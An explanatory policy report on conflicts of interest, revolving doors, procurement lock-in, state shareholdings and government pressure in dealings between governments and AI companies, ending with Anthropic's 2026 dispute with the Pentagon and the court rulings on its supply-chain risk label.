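The main American rule, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, is a criminal statute that bars executive-branch officials, paid or unpaid, from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests. The interests of an official's spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer also count, as do those of any company with which the official is discussing a job. Violations carry up to a year in prison, or up to five years if wilful.

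Suppose the Commerce Department appoints an engineer as a part-time adviser and asks her whether to loosen limits on exporting advanced AI chips. She has $300,000 in a private fund that owns shares in AI developers and a chip maker. A government ethics lawyer would ask five questions:

1. Is she an official? Her appointment makes her one, even without pay. Someone who sits on an advisory committee to represent an industry usually isn't, because everyone knows whose views she is there to give.
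2. Is this a "particular matter"? A discussion of America's whole trade strategy would be too broad. A rule on AI chip exports is narrow enough, since it affects an identifiable group of companies, and so is a single company's export licence.
3. Is she taking part? Giving advice counts, even if somebody else makes the decision.
4. Would the decision directly and predictably affect what she owns? Looser limits should let the chip maker sell more, which would raise the value of the fund.
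5. Does an exemption apply? The federal ethics office has exempted diversified mutual funds, as well as holdings of up to $50,000 in mutual funds that concentrate on one sector. Her private fund is neither.

She therefore can't advise on the rule yet, and she has three ways to deal with the conflict.

The simplest remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal. An adviser with a stake in a fund that invests in AI companies tells her supervisor about it, skips meetings on matters that could affect the fund and doesn't read the drafts. The department then loses the advice it hired her to give. This loss is especially large in AI policy because a person with a stake in the whole industry would have to sit out most of the important questions.

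She could remove the conflict by selling her share of the fund before she gives any advice, but private funds often lock in their investors for years. Congress lets full-time officials who have to sell assets postpone the capital-gains tax, but it doesn't let part-time special government employees do the same.

The third option is a waiver. The official who appointed her can let her take part if she first discloses the holding and it is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of her work. A waiver is easy to defend if the fund is 2% of her total wealth of $15 million, but would be hard to justify if it is 40% of $750,000. Members of formal advisory committees face an easier test, under which the government's need for the person must outweigh the potential conflict. The official can also limit a waiver, for example by letting her explain what a chip can do but not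 recommend an export limit.

### The waivers for David Sacks

Trump chose Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks became a special government employee and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He and the firm sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, including at least $85 million of his own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*.

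On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to the memo quoted by The Lever. The waiver let Sacks work on rules for the whole crypto industry but did not cover decisions about a single company. In June the White House posted a second memo, which covered AI. Citing that memo, Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. He and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government-ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis.

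Sacks gave up valuable assets, and special government employees often receive waivers. The number of his investments is a poor measure of the size of the conflict, because 400 small stakes can be worth less than one large one. To judge its size, outsiders would need to know each stake's value and its share of his wealth. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a letter to the federal ethics office that outsiders couldn't check the waiver's factual claims because his financial disclosure form wasn't public.

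Limiting the crypto waiver to general rules also protects the public less than it may seem, because an investor with small stakes in several hundred companies could gain much more from a rule that favours the whole industry than from a contract for any one of them.

Sacks could keep his job at Craft because he was a special government employee, limited to 130 days of government work. Full-time officials may not accept private pay for their government work, but special government employees can, because Congress expected them to serve only briefly. In September 2025, eight Democratic and independent members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Craft said he was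 splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

The answer depends on what counts as a day. According to the letter, the ethics office's guidance is that a day counts if the employee is paid for it or does more than trivial work. A few hours of calls about AI policy from California would therefore count as a full day. The White House said it counted the days Sacks did his government job, but it hadn't published the number.

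AI Directory reports that Sacks eventually said he was no longer a special government employee because he had reached the day limit. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists him, as of July 2026, as a former AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's science council. If he has no other federal appointment, section 208 doesn't apply to the advice he gives there. The day limit would then have ended his job and its ethics duties, but not his regular access to the president.

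### Officers who keep their company jobs

On 13 June 2025, the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) describes their new unit as a group of part-time senior advisers working on specific projects. Later that month, the Army still hadn't said which projects, according to *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually* (Defense One, 2025).

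Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that the four executives would not recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the commissioning ceremony. Army spokesman Steve Warren replied that the officers were "not making acquisition decisions" and that the Army had no interest in favouring one company. The Army also told Breaking Defense (2025) that it would try to prevent conflicts of interest involving the officers and their employers.

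The spokesman's answer is incomplete because section 208 covers advice as well as decisions. When reservists serve as special government employees, they may not advise the Army on a particular matter that affects their employers' finances. The law doesn't stop their companies from selling to the Army while they serve, and their part-time status loosens separate rules against representing a company before the government. An officer could therefore avoid every contract decision and still help define a problem that his company is well placed to solve.

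A year later the Army said in general terms that the group had influenced the analysis of munitions supply-chain data, investments in the Army's own factories and depots, and strategies for autonomous systems and defences against drones (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*). The first topic is close to the business of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, but the Army did not say which officer advised on what. In June 2026 the Army commissioned three more executives, including the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare. The Next Web noted that members' companies held billions of dollars in defence contracts.

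The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but almost all criticised how the Army had introduced the unit. Several worried that any future contract for one of the companies would look like favouritism, even if the company had earned it.

### From government to a company

Section 207 of the same title limits what former officials may do, without restricting who can hire them. The limits depend on what the person worked on and how senior she was:

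- A former official may never contact the government on someone else's behalf about a specific contract, case or agreement on which she worked personally and substantially.
- For two years, she may not do so about specific matters that were under her official responsibility during her last year, even if she didn't work on them herself.
- For one year, a senior official may not contact her old agency to seek official action for someone else. The most senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries, must wait two years.

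Part-time officials who served fewer than 60 days in their last year are exempt from the one-year ban. Most of these limits cover only contact with the government, so a former official can usually privately advise her new employer on how to approach her old colleagues.

The agreement between the testing centre and Anthropic is a specific matter of this kind. If Kelly worked on it personally and substantially, she can never represent Anthropic to the government about it. She can explain to Anthropic's staff how the centre generally works, as long as she doesn't reveal confidential information. Nothing suggests that she has broken these rules. But they can't prevent an official who hopes to join a company from treating it gently while still in office. Section 208 applies only once the official starts negotiating for the job or has an arrangement with the company.

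Britain's rules cover more but have less force. For two years after leaving office, former ministers are expected to seek official advice before accepting a job and normally may not lobby the government. Rishi Sunak, who created what is now the AI Security Institute when he was prime minister, took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, 15 months after leaving office. The committee that reviewed the jobs warned that people could see them as giving the companies unfair access and influence. It told Sunak not to lobby the government for the companies or advise them on winning government contracts. He said he would give the pay to charity.

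Breaking such conditions carries no criminal penalty. That same month the government closed the committee and gave former ministers' cases to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards. A former minister who seriously breaks the rules may now have to repay severance money, a small loss for someone with a well-paid technology job. The two-year time limit also leaves out many politicians. George Osborne, who was chancellor until 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its work with governments, more than seven years after his limit had expired.

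### What a connection is worth

A company that hires a former official gets both her knowledge and her contacts, so it is hard to tell which one it is paying for. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the two by studying Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress, and measuring how their revenue changed when that politician left office. When a senator retires, a lobbyist who used to work for him loses a contact in the Senate but still knows as much about tax law as before.

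Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. Similarly, Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to switch to the new subject too, which is hard to explain if clients pay mainly for expertise.

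These results show that clients pay for access, but not that access changes policy, because clients may overestimate what a phone call can achieve. The 24% figure is an average for former congressional staff, and nobody has made a similar estimate for AI companies or the US testing centre. Much of the remaining 76% could reflect expertise, although some may come from the lobbyist's other contacts.

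Research on officials who later take private-sector jobs is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them, which supports the fear that officials go easy on future employers. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed employers how skilled they were. An evaluator at an AI testing body could advance her career by finding a dangerous flaw, which might impress a developer, or by not looking too hard, which might avoid annoying it. Publishing test results would make finding flaws more rewarding, because other employers could see what she had found.

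### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

Scientific advisers can have conflicts of interest even if they never hold a government post. The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the technology each year. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft (CTV News). The panel's founding resolution set no rules of procedure, whereas the UN-backed panels on climate and biodiversity have rules that cover conflicts of interest (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*).

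On 25 September 2026 the British news site Byline Times reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). The UN had earlier presented disclosure as the main safeguard in its *FAQ* on the panel. Members had to declare any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and the UN would not review or approve their findings.

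A tie to a company's funder is more distant than a salary from the company. The donor may want the company to succeed, or may be paying for research into its dangers, so any bias could run in either direction. The UN's acknowledgement weakens the claim that disclosure would keep the panel impartial, because somebody also has to decide what a member with a conflict may work on. It doesn't show that anyone changed a finding.

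Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden raised this problem in July, before the investigation. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the panel's first report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts, conditions or declarations by individual members. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture". Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the site that published their article had received money from Omidyar.

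Tucker and colleagues explain that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommend that the AI panel publish declarations and have a committee that can require members to recuse themselves. They also recommend pooling governments' money so that no donor's contribution is linked to a particular report. Governments can create conflicts of interest too. For example, Ukraine objected to the expert Russia nominated because of his reported links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

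### Keeping the skill and limiting the conflict

Governments are short of technical staff, and an agency that accepted only people with no industry ties would rarely get anyone who had trained a frontier model. Agencies also need specialists quickly, and the Army says it has cut the time needed to commission one from outside from more than 18 months to about six. Strict rules on selling shares can also drive away people whose wealth is mostly in one private company, and those people may know its models best.

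The need for skill justifies hearing from these people, but not giving them every role. An engineer can explain how a model gets around a safeguard without helping to choose the penalty for a company whose model does so. The officials of 1917 made a similar distinction when they had industries speak through their own committees. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar arrangement for the UN, with an expert committee free of direct ties to industry or government and a separate council for industry. In July 2026 the UN and its telecommunications agency convened a separate AI commission whose members included Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams. Executives can argue openly for their companies' interests in such a body, as long as nobody presents its advice as independent science.

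The Pentagon's existing talent-exchange programme is a useful model for company staff who join the government. Employees can work in the department for a limited time while their companies keep paying them. The conflict-of-interest statute applies to them, they can't perform work that only the government may do, and they may not see secrets that would be commercially valuable to their employer. Under these rules, an engineer on the exchange could help improve a test of AI models, but couldn't read a rival's submission or decide whether her own company had passed.

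Waivers would also be easier to judge if each one listed the size of the holding, its share of the person's wealth and the decisions it covers. The White House could publish those details without revealing company secrets. It could also publish the number of days each part-time official has worked, which would have answered most of the questions members of Congress asked Sacks. Stricter rules on the jobs officials take after leaving government involve a harder trade-off. Banning former officials from giving private advice about matters they handled would close the largest gap in section 207, but a long ban on any job in the industry would discourage specialists from joining the government. Agencies that can pay enough to keep their own experts face less of this trade-off, but the US testing centre has a small budget and cannot come close to matching AI companies' pay.

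## Public contracts, shared infrastructure and state investment

An agency that can't afford to employ AI specialists can still buy the models they build. Many of these purchases create little dependence, because the agency can switch to another supplier the next year if it finds a better one. An agency depends on a supplier when replacing it would take a lot of money and time. The size of the contract is a poor guide to dependence, since a ministry might need only a month to replace software that costs $100 million a year but two years to remove software it bought for $1.

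An agency's dependence on a company also affects that company's standing. Officials have to keep talking to a supplier they can't easily replace, at first about faults and upgrades and later about what the agency should buy next.

### How a purchase turns into dependence

An agency's dependence on a supplier often starts with a cheap trial. Employees get used to the product, save instructions that work well with it and build small tools around it. Records then pile up in the supplier's system. The agency's security staff approve that system for sensitive data, and a rival's product would have to go through the same review before anyone could use it.

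When the agency plans a larger system, it asks the people who know the current one best, and many of them work for the supplier. Those employees may, in good faith, recommend a feature that only their company's product has. If the agency then requires that feature, rivals can't win the contract.

Officials have good reasons for each step. A trial can save them from a long contract for something that doesn't work, and approval rules can keep unvetted chatbots away from tax records. But no single official decides to make the government dependent on a supplier, so nobody weighs the difficulty of leaving against the benefits.

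### The one-dollar offers

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other US agencies. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that participating federal agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency for one year. OpenAI also offered training and an online community for government users. The earlier federal price was $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

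GSA added ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to its main purchasing schedule the day before OpenAI announced its $1 offer, according to GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). All three companies could therefore sell to agencies, but OpenAI's price put pressure on the other two, as The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Enterprise to the U.S. Government for $1* pointed out. Anthropic matched the offer within a week. Google then asked 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. A small developer probably can't give up a year of federal revenue to win users, as companies of this size can.

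GSA says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. It negotiated a 27-month agreement with OpenAI to follow the $1 trial, due to start on 1 October 2026, with a 50% discount on pay-per-use prices and no minimum order. An agency can therefore stop using ChatGPT without paying a penalty, though it would still have to retrain its staff and rebuild its tools. The bill also rises with use, so agencies whose employees got into the habit of using ChatGPT during the trial year will pay the most.

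GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. It does not explain how it calculated the savings. If it compared the nominal prices with the old price per user, the total includes savings on many subscriptions that agencies would never have bought.

### What a free year can cost

A fictional example shows when a nominal price is a bad deal. An agency with 10,000 employees wants an AI service for five years, which normally costs $1.5 million a year. One supplier asks $1 for the first year and will set its price for the other four when that year ends. This supplier stores the agency's records in a format that only its own software can read. A second supplier asks $1.5 million every year and uses an open format.

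Leaving the first supplier after a year would cost $4 million. That covers moving the records, rebuilding tools, conducting a new security review and paying two companies during a 12-month changeover. Leaving the second would cost $300,000 and take two months.

After the free year, the agency could switch to a rival for $6 million over four years, plus $4 million in moving costs, for a total of $10 million. The first supplier can therefore charge up to $2.5 million a year without giving the agency a financial reason to leave. In this example, it charges $2.4 million a year.

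| | $1 offer | Higher bid, portable data |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1 | $1.5 million |
| Years 2 to 5 | $2.4 million a year | $1.5 million a year |
| Five-year total | $9.6 million | $7.5 million |
| Cost of leaving after year 1 | $4 million | $0.3 million |
| Time needed to leave | 12 months | 2 months |

The $1 offer costs $2.1 million more. In general, if p is the normal yearly price and S is the cost of leaving, the first supplier can collect up to 4p + S over the five years, while the second collects 5p. The free year can therefore cost the agency money whenever leaving costs more than a year's normal service (S > p).

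If the first supplier had also used an open format, S would be $300,000 and the agency would pay at most $6.3 million. The $1 offer would then be a bargain. A real supplier may charge less than the maximum, since it wants other agencies' business and has to negotiate with GSA again, but an agency shouldn't have to rely on that. Before the trial begins, when other companies are still competing for the work, it can ask for a fixed price for later years and a usable export format.

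### Defence contracts and the Genesis Mission

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The four contracts were worth up to $800 million in total, but the Pentagon guaranteed much less. Bowden (2025) describes them as two-year contracts for developing secure AI systems for defence missions.

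The next round included more companies. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", in the words of the Pentagon's press release (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026). Anthropic was not included because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

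The Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science that Trump launched in November 2025, also brings companies into close contact with the government. The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. The laboratories have decades of experimental data and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Because the companies need these resources, the laboratories have a stronger bargaining position than a government office that only wants to buy a chatbot.

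### Britain's memoranda

Britain's memorandum with OpenAI was the second of three. The government signed the first with Anthropic in February 2025 and the third with Google DeepMind that December, and it published all three. None is legally binding, so neither side could sue if the other stopped cooperating. The cooperation covers the use of AI in public services as well as model testing.

Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that officials at Britain's technology department call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to develop the tools further instead of buying them off the shelf. The article criticises how little the public knows about governments' AI systems. The choice of word matters because procurement law makes departments open many contracts to competition and publish the awards, while a memorandum carries no such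 duty. A company that has spent a year learning what a department needs will also have an advantage when the department later invites bids.

In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for its main public website. Anthropic may have won the work because of the memorandum or because it had the best product. To find out, an outsider would need to see the contract and the losing bids, and a published memorandum contains neither.

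The British government also builds some AI tools itself. One of them, Consult, sorts the public's responses to government consultations and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International. Because civil servants built the software around the model, they can probably switch models without rebuilding it. Being able to switch would matter most if a department used Consult for a consultation on AI regulation. OpenAI's model would then help group public comments about OpenAI, and officials would want to compare its groupings with those from another company's model.

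### The argument of infrastructural capture

Critics fear that many such arrangements could add up to something larger. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, describe a "privatization-dependency loop" between large technology companies and the US government. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agencies hand complex work to private companies that have better technology.
2. The agencies come to depend on those companies' systems and expertise.
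3. Dependence gives the companies political leverage.
4. The companies use their leverage to win a larger part in the next round of outsourcing, and the loop starts again.

Späth and Molinero Junior conclude that, unless governments intervene, the loop could gradually lead to state capture, by which they mean private control over public decisions. They distinguish this from privatisation, in which companies take over the work but officials can still make the decisions.

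The United Fruit Company built railways and ports in Central America and intervened in the region's politics, and oil companies helped write treaties. But the US government could run its own offices without these earlier companies. Cloud and AI companies now store the government's records and analyse its information. Officials also find complex AI systems hard to audit, so they may have to ask the supplier whether its system works.

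The first step is true of AI. The second depends on the cost of leaving, which varies by contract. The evidence for the third is mixed. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements are a counterexample, since officials said that signing with several companies would prevent "AI vendor lock" (PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) also reports that ChatGPT and other models would replace Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Any leverage Anthropic had from being hard to replace was not enough to keep that work.

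This is good evidence that one AI company can't dictate terms to the world's largest military, but we can infer less from it about the industry as a whole. The Pentagon already had contracts with three other frontier developers, which a town council or a small agency wouldn't have. It has not published what the change cost, which would show how dependent it had been on Anthropic. It also replaced Anthropic with other American AI companies that share many of the same interests, such as cheap electricity for data centres. Having eight suppliers weakens each one's position in price negotiations, but does little to reduce their influence when they want the same policy.

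An agency with many AI suppliers can still depend on only a few companies. TechSpot notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing systems on which AI models run, in addition to their own AI products. If an agency buys models from five developers but runs them all on one company's cloud, it depends heavily on that company.

Open-weight models are another way for an agency to avoid depending on a model's developer. An agency that downloads a model can run it on any suitable computer for as long as it likes, and the developer can't raise the price or switch it off. TechSpot interprets the Pentagon's choice of Nvidia and Reflection as a push towards open-source AI. An agency would still have to pay for hardware, security checks and staff who can maintain the model. Governments have trouble hiring such staff, so many agencies would pay a contractor instead and come to depend on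 it, though a contractor is easier to replace than the developer of a closed model.

Experience with older software suggests that changing suppliers is possible but slow. Munich's city government moved about 15,000 computers from Microsoft Windows to the free Linux system over roughly a decade. In 2017 its council voted to go back, which meant paying for a second migration. Critics of the project blamed the reversal on software that didn't work well together, while supporters blamed it on politics.

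The fourth step of the argument needs evidence that a supplier used its position to shape a later purchase or policy. Späth and Molinero Junior present the loop as a risk and cite many forms of corporate influence, including research funding and industry-funded staff in Congress. Most of these would exist even if the government bought nothing from the companies. Their theory is best read as a warning about contracts that are hard to leave, and officials can make leaving easier one contract at a time.

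### Government shares in AI companies

A government that owned part of an AI company would be tied to it more closely than any customer is. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the United States already owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum-computing companies, often acquired in return for federal money that originally came without such a condition. In the best-known case, it took a 9.9% stake in Intel in August 2025.

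In 2025 OpenAI first suggested that AI companies give the government shares, and in April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy document. The Next Web compares that plan with a later one by Senator Bernie Sanders. In June Trump said that he would call in AI executives to discuss giving something back to the public. This surprised the companies, according to the headline of NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea.

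In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Someone familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary". A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because no existing law covers it the way the CHIPS Act covered the Intel deal (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026)). OpenAI wanted other developers to give a similar share, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of joining, according to Tom's Hardware. No public agreement had followed by early December 2026.

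Sanders's bill would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, payable in shares (Roll Call (2026)). The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would use the shares' votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders estimates that a 5% annual dividend from the resulting sovereign wealth fund could pay every American more than $1,000 (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

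In a critical analysis, the American Action Forum explains that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the public to own half of it. Each existing owner would keep the same number of shares but own half as much of the company. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders introduced the bill, so it had little chance. He can try again under the Democratic majority in 2027, but a president can veto the bill.

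The two plans would give the government very different amounts of control. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can't decide a vote alone, and in the Intel deal the government took no board seat and agreed to support the board on most matters. A commission with half the votes could stop a release, which would give officials a power over OpenAI that they lack under the voluntary testing agreements.

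However, even a small stake could give the government a financial reason to regulate a company leniently. OpenAI has been aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion (Reuters, cited in The Financial Express), which would make a 5% stake worth $50 billion. If officials delayed a dangerous model and the share price fell by 4%, the public would lose $2 billion on paper. This conflict already existed when the idea became public, because the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. The conflict-of-interest statute would normally bar an official who owns OpenAI shares from taking part in that decision, but it has no such rule for a stake the government owns.

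Intel's experience gives some support to this worry. After the government became a shareholder, Lutnick called other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, according to a New York Times account cited by a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The speaker called a government in this position a company's "chief salesperson". Intel's shares rose nearly 400% in less than a year, although Axios notes that other chip stocks rose too.

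The financial incentive can be exaggerated. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury already gains more from an AI company's taxable profits than it would from 5% of its shares. A shareholding would add an interest in particular companies. If the government owned part of OpenAI alone, it would gain when OpenAI took customers from Anthropic. Owning shares in every large developer would remove that reason for favouritism, but the government would still lose money on any rule that made the whole industry less valuable. Voters who expected $1,000 a year from AI companies might also oppose such rules.

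There may be little money to share for some time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". A tax on profits or on AI use could raise money without making the government a shareholder, and would not need to change with each company's share price. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed government stakes altogether but admitted that Sanders's idea appealed even to some conservatives (Ma (2026)).

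If Congress does choose shares, it matters who holds them. Lutnick oversees the US testing centre, has ordered export controls on Anthropic's models and has negotiated government stakes in other companies. If he also ran an AI wealth fund, one cabinet member would oversee the testing of the companies' models, restrict their sales and manage a fund that profits from their success. A separate fund with no role in testing would avoid most of this problem, but it would give up the control that Sanders wants, which depends on using the shares to regulate the companies.

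Quartz suggests that America's allies could also question whether a partly state-owned OpenAI can act independently of its government, as Washington did with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

China has more experience of combining these roles. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) uses company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents to examine how the Chinese state acts as investor, regulator and buyer in its dealings with firms such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek. As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while managers, often the founders, run the business. As a regulator, it sets national goals that local governments pursue with subsidies and tax breaks more than with punishment, and companies help shape the rules. As a buyer, it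 tightly limits what companies can do with government data, so they often train their products on other data.

Cheng and Lim use these findings to argue against the common view that Chinese AI companies are simply instruments of the state. They acknowledge that public documents can't reveal every channel of influence. A phone call from a party official, for example, would not appear in a company's constitution. A Chinese founder is also less likely than an American one to win a court case against the government, so the same small stake may give the government more influence in China.

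Their work is still useful for the American debate because it focuses on the rights attached to a stake. A US fund that held 5% of OpenAI and had a special right to veto unsafe releases could do more for safety than one that held 10% but had promised to vote with the board. OpenAI would probably find the second arrangement easier to offer.

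## Government pressure on companies, and its legal limits

A government can pressure an AI company without owning any of it, because officials control the contracts, clearances and invitations that give the company standing and can take them away. A company that knows this may do what officials want without being ordered to. Officials then have informal influence over the company, just as the company may have over them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the clearest case so far of a frontier AI company losing its standing with part of a government.

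### How Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and gave it one of the AI contracts it awarded in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

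In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails that appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would protect people less than it seemed to.

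Officials thought a supplier shouldn't be making these decisions. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time whenever they needed an exception. He also feared that Anthropic might disable its software, because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

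On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs, and so treat Anthropic as indispensable to the military rather than as a danger to it.

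Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. According to the court's March decision, reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, under these orders the National Endowment for the Arts couldn't have used Claude to design its website, and a company that ran its customer-service chatbot on Claude couldn't have been a defence contractor.

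The General Services Administration immediately suspended Claude on its AI platform. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

Even so, Anthropic kept some of its standing with the government. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, after a judge suspended the measures, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the NSA was using it. In September, Amodei signed the Joint Commitment beside the president, who had earlier called Anthropic "out-of-control".

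### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth based the label on two statutes with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
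| What that party might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | A district judge in California struck down the label on 27 August 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upheld the label 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

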